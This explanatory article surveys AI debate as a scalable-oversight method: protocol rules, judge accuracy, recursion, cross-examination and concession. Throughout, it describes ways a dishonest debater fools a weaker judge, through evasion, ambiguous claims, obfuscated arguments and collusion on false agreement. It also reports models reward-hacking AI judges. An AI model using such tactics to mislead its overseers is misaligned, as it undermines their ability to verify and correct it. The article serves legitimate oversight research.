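# Debate Rules, Judge Accuracy and Collusion in AI Oversight

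## How is a debate between two AI systems meant to help a judge?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check directly. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do decides which is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. The verdict can serve as the answer or as a reward that trains the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

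In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they cannot, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Replacing the human raters with an AI model does not solve this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model in training finds systematic errors in the AI judge's ratings, so that its reward rises while its work gets worse.

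In a debate, a second system points out flaws in the first system's work, and the two can keep responding to each other until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to check. One round of criticism may not be enough, because an alleged flaw may itself be too hard for a person to assess, and the criticism may have flaws that somebody must point out.

### The 2018 game

Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

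1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. Scoring is zero-sum: one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

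Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. The judge can hardly assess this answer on its own, since there may be a better destination the judge hasn't thought of. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge now leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have been confident but wrong after any of these statements, so the debate ends only when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

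The full case for or against Alaska is a tree, with a branch for every rival destination, further branches for the objections to each rival, and others for the replies. With twenty rivals, ten objections to each and ten replies to each objection, the tree would have 2,000 endings. The debate follows one path, which can represent the rest if both debaters choose well. If Bob had known a rival that was harder to attack than Bali, he would have named it, and if Alice had known a worse problem with Bali than the passport, she would have raised it. A debater therefore needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, which Irving and colleagues expect some human judges to find unintuitive. It also follows that a debater who changes course should lose. If Alice had answered "no, Hawaii", she would have admitted that Bali beats Alaska. Irving and colleagues grant that this is unnatural among people,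 who learn from each other as they talk.

Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, the best strategy against a good opponent is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical hypothesis, which may be true in one setting and false in another. It holds only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and the judge can recognise the flaw once it is shown. The first condition can fail when one debater is much stronger than the other and tells lies its opponent cannot refute, which is one reason to set a model against a copy of itself. The second can fail when the judge already believes the falsehood. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, add that a weak judge may be unable to follow either the truth or the lie, in which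 case the better argument has no particular advantage.

An analogy with computational complexity theory indicates how much debate could achieve with perfect play. In the analogy, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one system presents an answer with supporting evidence and this judge checks it, the pair can solve the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If two systems argue before the same judge, for a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the question's length, they can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP and is almost certainly much larger. Counting the primes in a huge range shows how this works. Alice states the total and the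 count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty such steps. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

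Their one reported experiment with AI debaters used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, instead of language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two search programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. From six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. After a debate of six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison somewhat favors debate, because the unaided classifier chose among ten digits, while in the debate it chose between only the two that the players had claimed. In a variant, the liar did not have to name its digit in advance and won whenever the classifier picked any wrong digit. The honest player then won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. Making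 the liar commit to an answer before the first move therefore raised the honest player's win rate by 14.5 percentage points, an early sign that the rules matter as well as the debaters. The experiment is only slight evidence about debates in language, because the players could reveal only real pixels, while debaters using language can make false statements.

### What the judge lacks

Later experiments mostly report judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. When the judge chooses between two answers, guessing gives 50%, so the figure means little without a comparison, such as the accuracy of the judge's unaided answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, put the question directly to the judge model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,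 but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, one expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, but no opponent replies. The consultant is randomly assigned the correct answer half the time, and may write twice as much per turn as a debater so the judge reads about as much in either format. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues as well for false answers as for true ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to ordinary use, where a person questions a single model and then decides whether to accept its answer.

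Consultancy in this form is easy to beat, because a judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it thinks correct. The consultant model in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments chose correctly on 84% of the text questions that came without a source article, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 84% on those questions. How much it matters that debate "beats consultancy" therefore depends on who chose the consultant's side.

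Experiments also differ in how the judge is weaker than the debaters. In some, there is an information gap, meaning that the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues posed questions about science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters in length. The debaters had the full story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations, which made up at most 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge's lack of knowledge stands in for a lack of capability. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account that accompanied the original paper, describes the same substitution in the digit experiment.

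When there is a capability gap, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but has less skill. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired a debater that solved 62.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles with a judge that solved 12.5%. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debate little-known scientific and technological developments before people with no expertise in them.

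Whether the judge lacks information or capability affects what a good result proves. When the judge cannot see the text, a debate can help simply by bringing out the right passage, which is no help to a judge who already has the text. Jiang and colleagues consider the information gap a poor stand-in for a difference in capability. They have a point, because a supervisor of very capable systems will often have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Experiments with a capability gap are closer to that situation, but their results are less consistent.

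### Answers, rewards and panels that vote

In most of these experiments, the models stay fixed and the verdict is used only as an answer, but Irving and colleagues intended debate for training. The verdict determines the debaters' rewards, so over many debates they learn what wins. After training, the developer can stop the game after step 2 and use the answer without any debate. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment uses this arrangement. Alice solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, the same model under a different prompt, criticises the solution. A weaker judge model then votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The rewards always add up to one, which gives the players the same incentives as zero-sum scoring.

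A judge's mistake does more harm in training than when debate is used to answer a question, where it leads to only one wrong answer. In training, the mistake also rewards the behaviour that led to it, so the debaters will repeat that behaviour. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches a model to use flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. A protocol that performs well with untrained debaters may therefore fail once they have trained against its judge. Kenton and colleagues stress in their 2024 work that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters that have converged in training.

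In AI research, "debate" can also mean multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and take a majority vote. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) uses this procedure, which has no outside judge and no winner. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that most of the benefit comes from the vote. With five copies of one small model, a vote on the initial answers averaged about 77% accuracy across seven benchmarks, against 74% for the best discussion format and 72% for a single model. These results are not evidence against debate before a judge, because the models in multi-agent debate are not rewarded for exposing each other's errors.

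### The rules a designer can set

A debate protocol is the full set of rules, roles and rewards under which debaters argue and a judge decides. Its structural rules concern the form of the debate and leave the content to the debaters. The main choices are these:

- Sides. The designer can assign them, as Michael and colleagues did, or let the debaters choose, as in the 2018 game. In Elasky and colleagues' version one debater proposes an answer and a critic then agrees or disagrees.
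- Turn order. Debaters can speak simultaneously or one after the other, which gives someone the last word. Michael and colleagues also held back each round's speeches until both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay could have given the lie away.
- Number of rounds. Carro and colleagues fixed it at three, with at most 100 words per turn. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, at a small cost in points for every further round.
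- Quotation. Where the judge cannot see a text, debaters may quote from it, and software confirms that the words are really there.
- Recursion, which narrows the debate to one disputed sub-claim whose outcome decides the whole.
- Cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later debate and can show the judge any inconsistent answers.
- Concession. A debater may have to accept a valid objection while still defending its own answer. Some protocols go further and let it change its answer to the opponent's.
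- Agreement. The judge can treat a point on which both debaters agree as settled, or check it regardless.

How much a judge can learn from the debaters' agreement depends on the scoring. In the 2018 game, a debater who gives up its answer loses, so agreement reached during the debate would be rare. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but nobody can define honesty in advance, so they saw a danger that the two could collude on false statements that sound consistent. Even an ordinary scoring rule can create a common interest. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability the judge gave its answer, so the debaters' combined score is highest when the judge remains at 50–50. Their debaters had little reason to exploit this because they were people competing on leaderboards.

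Jiang and colleagues replaced competition between debaters with a shared aim of finding the correct answer. Debaters may adopt each other's answers, and the analysis assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both agree. If two capable systems start from different answers and converge, a weak judge can learn something from that without following the argument. But they may converge on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and then no opponent remains to object. The analysis also assumes that debaters generally follow instructions and reason reliably. If debaters instead want the judge to accept a falsehood, agreeing on it becomes more useful to them as the judge learns to trust agreement. The question is whether other debate rules can protect the judge from false agreement without making honest agreement uninformative.

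## Why did free-form debates fail, and what did recursion and cross-examination add?

Recursion and cross-examination came out of experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people as the debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) explain in *Writeup* that people could stand in for AI systems because a physicist whom a layperson pays according to how good the answers look has the same incentive as a model trained on human ratings. Rules that reward honesty in human experts might therefore work for AI systems too. If nobody can find such rules for people, training AI experts will probably be hard as well.

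### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one, before a judge who knew less physics than either. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. It preferred the puzzles because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, which tests debate with a capability gap between debaters and judge. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos show how they behave, but nobody on the team could easily find a compelling explanation.

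In the early debates, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It would then compare their accuracy with two baselines, which were their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers tended to rush. The team switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then stopped looking for a statistical edge over a baseline and looked for rules that would give honesty an obvious, systematic advantage. Its target was for the judge to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

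Barnes and colleagues do not report reaching this target or give an accuracy figure, and they say their rules still had plenty of failures that were easy to find. In August 2020, Barnes was still looking for people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest debater. By then the judges were screened crowd workers who had five minutes for the final round. That December, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described the obfuscated argument, a way to cheat that the improved rules did not stop. Neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw in such an argument.

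The evidence from this work consists of observations by people who played and watched the debates. The team tested its rules mostly on itself, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. Such observations can establish that a trick exists and works on intelligent judges, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a new rule defeats it.

### How the dishonest debater escaped in free text

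An honest debater who finds the flaw in a false argument must still make the verdict depend on it. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often prevent this by not answering questions. In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question, which gained them time and changed the subject.

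Moves like this let the dishonest debater control the order of topics. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both sides ended up restating the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

Framing was another problem. The dishonest debater often broke the puzzle down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. If the breakdown was compelling, the honest debater spent the debate attacking it, which seemed to go worse than building their own case. The team responded with a symmetrical format in which both debaters wrote at the same time and each had to make a positive case as well as attack the other's.

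Better judges alone would not have fixed free-form debate. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes describes a judge listening to two physicists discuss a problem that the judge does not understand at all. Each physicist says the other has made a mistake. However closely the judge follows the discussion, they cannot tell which alleged mistake deserves attention. The physicists do know, and good rules would make use of their knowledge.

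### Recursion

The team's answer was to let the debaters narrow the dispute until so little remained that the judge could decide it. A round under the 2020 rules runs as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both support their side at the same time with two to four shorter claims, in at most 250 characters altogether.
2. Both then write objections to parts of the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
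3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections against them.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and everything else drops out of the dispute.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches a fixed depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater claims nine and so has to place an extra prime somewhere in that range.

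| Round | Dishonest debater | Honest debater | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine primes up to 20 | Eight | The numbers from 11 to 20 really contain four primes, so the lower half must supply five |
| 2 | Five primes up to 10 | Four | There really are three primes up to 5, so the rest must supply two |
| 3 | Two primes between 5 and 10 | One | Only 7 is prime |

The judge only has to check the few numbers in the last round, instead of counting all the primes up to 20. This is the halving procedure from the 2018 complexity analogy, carried out in words.

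As in the holiday example, the judge's confidence in the overall answer then depends on claims that neither debater disputed. Under the rules, the judge must therefore assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and treat as true any claim that both debaters accept.

Barnes and colleagues know that this assumption can be false. They argue that it only needs to make honesty the best strategy. If an honest debater beats every kind of dishonest one before such a judge, it hardly matters how the judge treats two liars. But a model may not reach the best strategy for a long time, if ever, and they admit that they have not worked out the consequences for training. A model gets no credit for lying a little less if the judge rewards only complete honesty, so it may never find the honest strategy.

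Someone also has to choose which dispute to pursue. In the 2020 rules, the team let the dishonest debater choose, to test the format under bad conditions. If the chooser is picked at random each time, the dishonest debater can raise the same question on every turn they get, and the debate keeps repeating itself. Barnes and Christiano's later version therefore deducts a small part of a debater's score in exchange for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, because reaching it wins the debate and wins back the points. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find. If neither debater will give up points, the debate ends. Barnes was as worried about draws as about dishonest wins, since a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

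True claims can together suggest a false conclusion, and an honest debater who may dispute only one claim at a time then has no false claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims support when taken together. Debaters can narrow the debate to that question, just as they can to a single claim.

The scoring for claims about probability also changed. Suppose an event is 98% likely, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A proper scoring rule removes this advantage by giving debaters the best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe, as long as training maximises expected score rather than the number of wins.

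### Claims with two readings

Barnes and Christiano list this structured format as their solution to evasion. However, it still allowed a subtler form of evasion, which recursion made easier. When debaters take a claim out of a larger argument, it loses the context that fixed its meaning, and 250 characters are rarely enough to restore that context.

A dishonest debater can use an ambiguous claim X to argue for a false conclusion Y. They argue that X is true and that X implies Y. One reading of X is true but does not imply Y, and another implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes that X is true, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the first reading. If the honest debater disputes that X implies Y, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the second. After recursion, the debate covers only one of the two steps, so the defence looks sound to the judge. This trick resembles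 the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

If X had only two readings, a single request for clarification would solve the problem. The problem becomes serious when explaining X precisely would take more text than the judge can read, so some ambiguity always remains. The judge cannot rule against every ambiguous debater, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

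The team met this problem in a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over the edge. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and losing some air hardly changes the iceberg's weight, so the total volume below the waterline stays practically the same. But more of that volume is now ice, and less is air. The iceberg's displacement therefore increases if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and stays the same if it means the ice with the air inside it.

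The argument depends on both meanings. The claim that displacement increases is true only of the ice, but the conclusion that the water must spill over follows only if displacement increases for the iceberg as a whole. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest debater challenged by using the meaning that suited it.

Like "displacement", the word "weight" was unclear. It could mean mass times gravity or the downward force on the object, which differ slightly because air also buoys things up. An honest debater could try to explain to the judge that the opponent had changed the meaning of a word during the debate. Barnes and colleagues found that this sometimes worked but was not reliable, and they expected it to work less well on topics less familiar than floating ice.

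### Cross-examination

Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began. This would not work, because an opponent can take an argument in too many directions for anyone to prepare for them all. She tells Filan that the solution came from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss's idea was to put the question to a version of the debater that does not know what happened later in the debate.

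When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater at that point. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, with the question and answer each limited to 200 characters. The opponent can ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. These exchanges take place outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on those that a debater quotes.

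In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. The copy can't tell which answer is safe because it doesn't know which part of the argument will be attacked.

- If it answers "ice alone", the honest debater accepts that more ice is now under water and disputes that the tub must overflow, which would require the total displacement to rise.
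- If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes and does not sink.
- If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination works because the honest debater learns what the dishonest debater's words mean before choosing which step to attack. In an ordinary debate, the honest debater chooses first, and the dishonest debater then decides what the words meant.

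The same thing happens in the primes example. In the last round, "between 5 and 10" could include 5 or leave it out. If it includes 5, the interval does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but the dishonest debater has already counted 5 among the three primes up to 5, so adding the two counts does not give five different primes up to 10. If it leaves out 5, the addition is valid but the interval contains only one prime. Under questioning, the dishonest debater commits to leaving 5 out, so the honest debater knows to attack the count. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

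Cross-examination can also build a stock of claims that both sides have committed to and the judge can then take as true. The protection depends entirely on the opponent, though, because only a debater who wants to expose the copy will question it. A false claim that both debaters are content to leave alone still passes.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In the complexity analogy, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues showed that it can settle nothing beyond that, because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript could search all possible debates and work out who wins. Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess the solution, which may be too long for anyone to write out, and only had to check it.

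The gain comes from removing ambiguity. Some computations take an exponential number of steps and use more memory at any moment than the judge can read. A dishonest debater can give a false result for such a computation and describe the state of its memory at the start, halfway through and at the end. If these descriptions were complete, the honest debater could identify the half that contains an error, and the debate could keep halving the computation. But the descriptions are too short to be complete. After two rounds, a vast number of possible middle states may fit each half, although none fits both. No manageable number of questions within the debate will then show which half is wrong.

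With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the game for any bit of the memory at any step of the computation. The copy does not know how the debate has gone, so its answers cannot depend on which branch the debate took. It is as though the dishonest debater had filled in a table in advance, with one entry for every bit at every step. The honest debater finds an error in the table and narrows the debate until only one step is in dispute and the judge can read the few bits involved. If the dishonest debater then changes one of those bits, the honest debater asks copies from the start about it several times and, with high probability, gets an answer that contradicts the change.

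This argument relies on strong assumptions about the debaters. The copies must be unable to communicate, and each debater must be trying to beat the other. The honest debater must also know what the dishonest one would answer, or at least how often it would give each answer. Without that knowledge, it could not find the error in a table that nobody has written down.

Barnes and colleagues derive this last condition from the fact that the debaters are copies of one model. A reader objected that two copies could reasonably work on different things and so come to know different things. The reply, given with a fair amount of uncertainty about such details, was that the debaters should share activations (the internal signals a network computes as it processes text) as well as trained weights. One network would in effect speak for both sides. Two ordinary chatbots with separate prompts do not meet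 the condition, even when they run on the same model.

The proofs for PSPACE and NEXP also give the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a proof of manageable length that a checker with access to random numbers can verify. Barnes agreed, in reply to another reader, that a simpler method works for those problems, in which each debater writes out a full argument beforehand and the opponent quotes from it. The NEXP result is therefore not a reliable guide to what debate can achieve with realistic debaters.

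Cross-examination can still save the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove this for tasks where a person could check a full written record of the reasoning, given enough time. Alice writes out the entire record, Bob points to the place where he thinks she went wrong, and the judge checks only that place. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the record is. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In their version without cross-examination, the judge's work grows roughly in line with the memory the reasoning uses, while with cross-examination it depends on the length of a single question and only logarithmically on the number of steps.

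Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to steps on which people disagree. In their example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude any with a clear methodological flaw. She estimates that three quarters of people would see such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, human raters examine that one study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her estimate. After training, no person takes part, and the user trusts Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection. The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces the judge's work further by applying cross-examination recursively to the judge's own computation. For any problem that an efficient debate can decide, the number of queries the judge needs then grows only with the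 logarithm of the problem's size.

### Practical limits and later tests

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and point to several promising examples, but they do not count how often it succeeded. Nor could they test it as designed, since nobody can save a copy of a person. They worked out two substitutes:

- *Backtracking.* If a debater's answer surprises the opponent, the debate returns to the round in question and continues from there with the answer fixed. This requires good faith, because a debater who is losing could keep sending the debate back.
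- *Teams of two.* A partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the same question. The other team then tries to tell the two answers apart, and wins if it can. The team had not tried this when the write-up appeared, and a reader pointed out that two honest partners might also differ if the question were obscure enough.

Barnes and colleagues worry most directly about a copy that evades questions. When asked whether it accepts a claim, the copy might reply that the question is badly framed and that the claim is neither true nor false. The honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the refusal. A debater who has declined to endorse a claim should not be able to rely on it later. Barnes and colleagues think this will usually be enough, because any argument must eventually include a specific claim. But they leave open that a mixture of evasion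 and inconsistency could defeat the rule, and they suspect that cross-examination may give a dishonest debater new ways to cause confusion and force a draw.

Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater under questioning does best when its copies give answers that agree with one another but that its opponent, also a copy of the same model, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where partners can't coordinate in secret and lose unless they make the same move. They think this game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one team could do better by switching. A model in training might therefore keep changing its behaviour without settling on honesty.

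Language models make copying easy because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the same model can be run again with the earlier messages of the debate deleted from its input. There still seems to be no direct experimental test of the rule with language models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) comes closest. It compared debates that human judges only read with debates in which they could interact with the models throughout, and found identical judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cited this result when they left judges' questions out of their 2024 experiments. The result is weak evidence against cross-examination, because the debaters being questioned could see the whole debate and fit each answer to it, which questioning an earlier copy prevents.

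## What does a rule to concede valid points ask of a debater?

Recursion and cross-examination make it harder for a debater to evade a valid objection. The OpenAI team's 2020 rules also let a debater concede the objection and keep defending its answer. In the holiday debate, Alice could admit that flights to Alaska cost more than she had said and still argue that Alaska is the best choice.

If Alice admitted that Bali was better and began to argue for it, she would be changing her answer, not just conceding a point. Jiang and colleagues allow debaters to change their answers, so their results concern a different rule. The judge still has a dispute to settle after Alice concedes a point, but may not have one after she changes her answer.

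Competitive debaters use "concede" in yet another sense. *Concede (or “Concession”)*, a glossary entry from the debating school Vancouver Debate, defines it as failing to respond to an opponent's argument. Judges generally treat this silence as agreement in the Public Forum format, but not always in the World Schools and British Parliamentary formats. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, applied the convention to language models by telling their debaters that dropped arguments count as conceded.

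A debater may leave an argument unanswered because it ran out of space, overlooked the argument or thought it too weak to need a reply, so silence is not necessarily a concession. Counting silence as agreement also favours whoever speaks last, because nobody can answer the final speech. Prasad and Nguyen's instructions limit this advantage by discounting replies saved for the final speech.

In the 2018 game, a debater that switches arguments loses, and debaters can't concede a single point. Irving and colleagues had fully trained debaters in mind, which would already be using the best arguments available. The rule is harsher on a debater with one careless claim in an otherwise sound case, because it gives that debater a reason to keep defending the claim.

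### Cede or challenge

Under the 2020 rules, the judge's eventual task is to decide whether a claim with an objection attached is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Unless the debate has reached its depth limit, each debater has two options for every objection against its argument:

- *Cede.* The objection becomes part of the debater's own argument, and the debater continues to defend its side with the correction included.
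- *Challenge.* The debater disputes the objection and accepts that the whole debate may depend on it.

Conceding an objection often has no direct effect on the verdict, because the debate moves on to a challenged objection if there is one. The concession only removes a possible topic for the next round. This can still help an honest debater when the dishonest one chooses the topic, because conceding a confusing side issue stops the opponent from taking the debate there.

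Concessions matter directly when the debaters cede every objection in a round. The debate then ends, and Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume two things:

- If the debaters had argued about any of the ceded objections, the judge would more likely than not have accepted it.
- None of the other claims has an obvious flaw that the judge would probably have recognised if a debater had pointed it out.

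So silence matters here too, but only for claims nobody objected to. If the debate ends at its depth limit, the judge makes neither assumption, because the debaters had no chance to challenge the last objections.

Researchers already disagreed that summer about how much a judge should infer from the lack of a challenge. abramdemski (2020) raised the question on an online forum in *How should AI debate be judged?*, and Christiano replied that the answer depends on how much of the debate remains. If N steps remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended all its statements in a debate of N steps. The lack of a challenge therefore means more when the debaters had more time to pursue one. Christiano added that the assumption fails early in training. Even after training, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a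 challenge.

### Why agreed claims count as true

The judge also takes as true any claim that both debaters accept, on the assumption that at least one of them is perfectly honest. Barnes and colleagues chose this assumption to make the judge's job easier. The judge looks for compelling evidence that one debater has lied or misled, and rules against that debater, without having to weigh the overall strength of two cases in an unfamiliar field.

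However, an honest debater can accept a false claim by mistake, or because it cannot find a flaw it suspects. Its agreement is good evidence that a claim is true only if it would have noticed an error and had a reason to dispute it.

In a later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, abramdemski finds it strange that a judge should believe claims about enormous computations until somebody disproves them. The judge could instead assess each claim on its merits, without assuming anything about whether the debaters could justify it. But in the complexity analogy, debate can settle everything in PSPACE only because the judge accepts most of the reasoning unchecked. If the judge has to verify the answer directly, the essay's argument extends only to problems in NP. A judge who distrusts agreement is therefore harder to fool with a false agreement but can settle far fewer questions.

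### When conceding pays

Suppose a debater only wants to win, the judge rules correctly on 80% of narrow disputes, and the round contains only one objection. If the debater challenges the objection, it wins 80% of the time when the objection is invalid but only 20% of the time when it is valid, because the judge would have to make a mistake. The debater compares its chance of winning by challenging with its chance of winning if it concedes the objection and the judge decides on the rest of the case.

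| Objection | Chance of winning after a challenge | Chance of winning after ceding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, minor | 20% | 50% | Cede |
| Valid, decisive | 20% | 5% | Challenge |
| Invalid, minor | 80% | 90% | Cede |
| Invalid, decisive | 80% | 5% | Challenge |

When a valid objection is minor, the debater concedes as the rule intends, because it would probably lose the point and can still argue from what remains. If the objection is decisive, conceding would leave the debater with almost nothing, so it challenges the objection in case the judge errs. The rule therefore produces minor concessions and sends decisive points to the next round. This is reasonable, since the judge should spend its time on the points that decide the answer. But nobody should expect a dishonest debater to admit the flaw that defeats its case, and catching that flaw still depends on how accurately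 the judge rules in the later round.

Invalid objections are more troubling. A debater with a strong case should concede an invalid objection if the point is minor, because challenging it would risk the whole debate on a judge who is wrong one time in five. The concession then shows that the debater didn't need the point, but it gives little evidence of whether the objection was right.

Barnes and colleagues saw this problem and gave their own example, in which a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. That debater gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if challenging it offers a better chance of winning than conceding it. Honest debaters will therefore concede some bad objections, while the judge assumes that it would probably have upheld them. With the invented numbers, though, the judge would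 have rejected the invalid minor objection 80% of the time.

Barnes and colleagues say they are fairly sure their instruction to the judge is wrong, but they offer no replacement. A correct instruction would depend on when debaters choose to cede, and that choice depends on what the judge will infer from it. The problem also weakens the rule about agreed claims, because when an honest debater cedes an invalid objection for tactical reasons, the judge takes something false as true. The point may be too minor to change the verdict, but anyone who relies on the transcript for more than the verdict can be misled.

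Whether a debater should concede a valid objection also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right 95% of the time, challenging the objection succeeds only 5% of the time, so even a debater with little case left gains nothing by doing so. If the judge is right 55% of the time, the challenge succeeds 45% of the time, and the debater should concede only if the rest of its case has a better chance than that. The rule therefore produces fewer concessions of valid points when the judge is less accurate and most needs them.

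### Making it cheaper to concede

Under zero-sum scoring, a losing debater has nothing to gain by conceding. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a different rule, under which a debater scores better by conceding than by losing the argument. The judge scores each statement as the debate proceeds. A debater gets one point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument, and the opponent then loses two. A debater who concedes or gives an unconvincing reply gets nothing.

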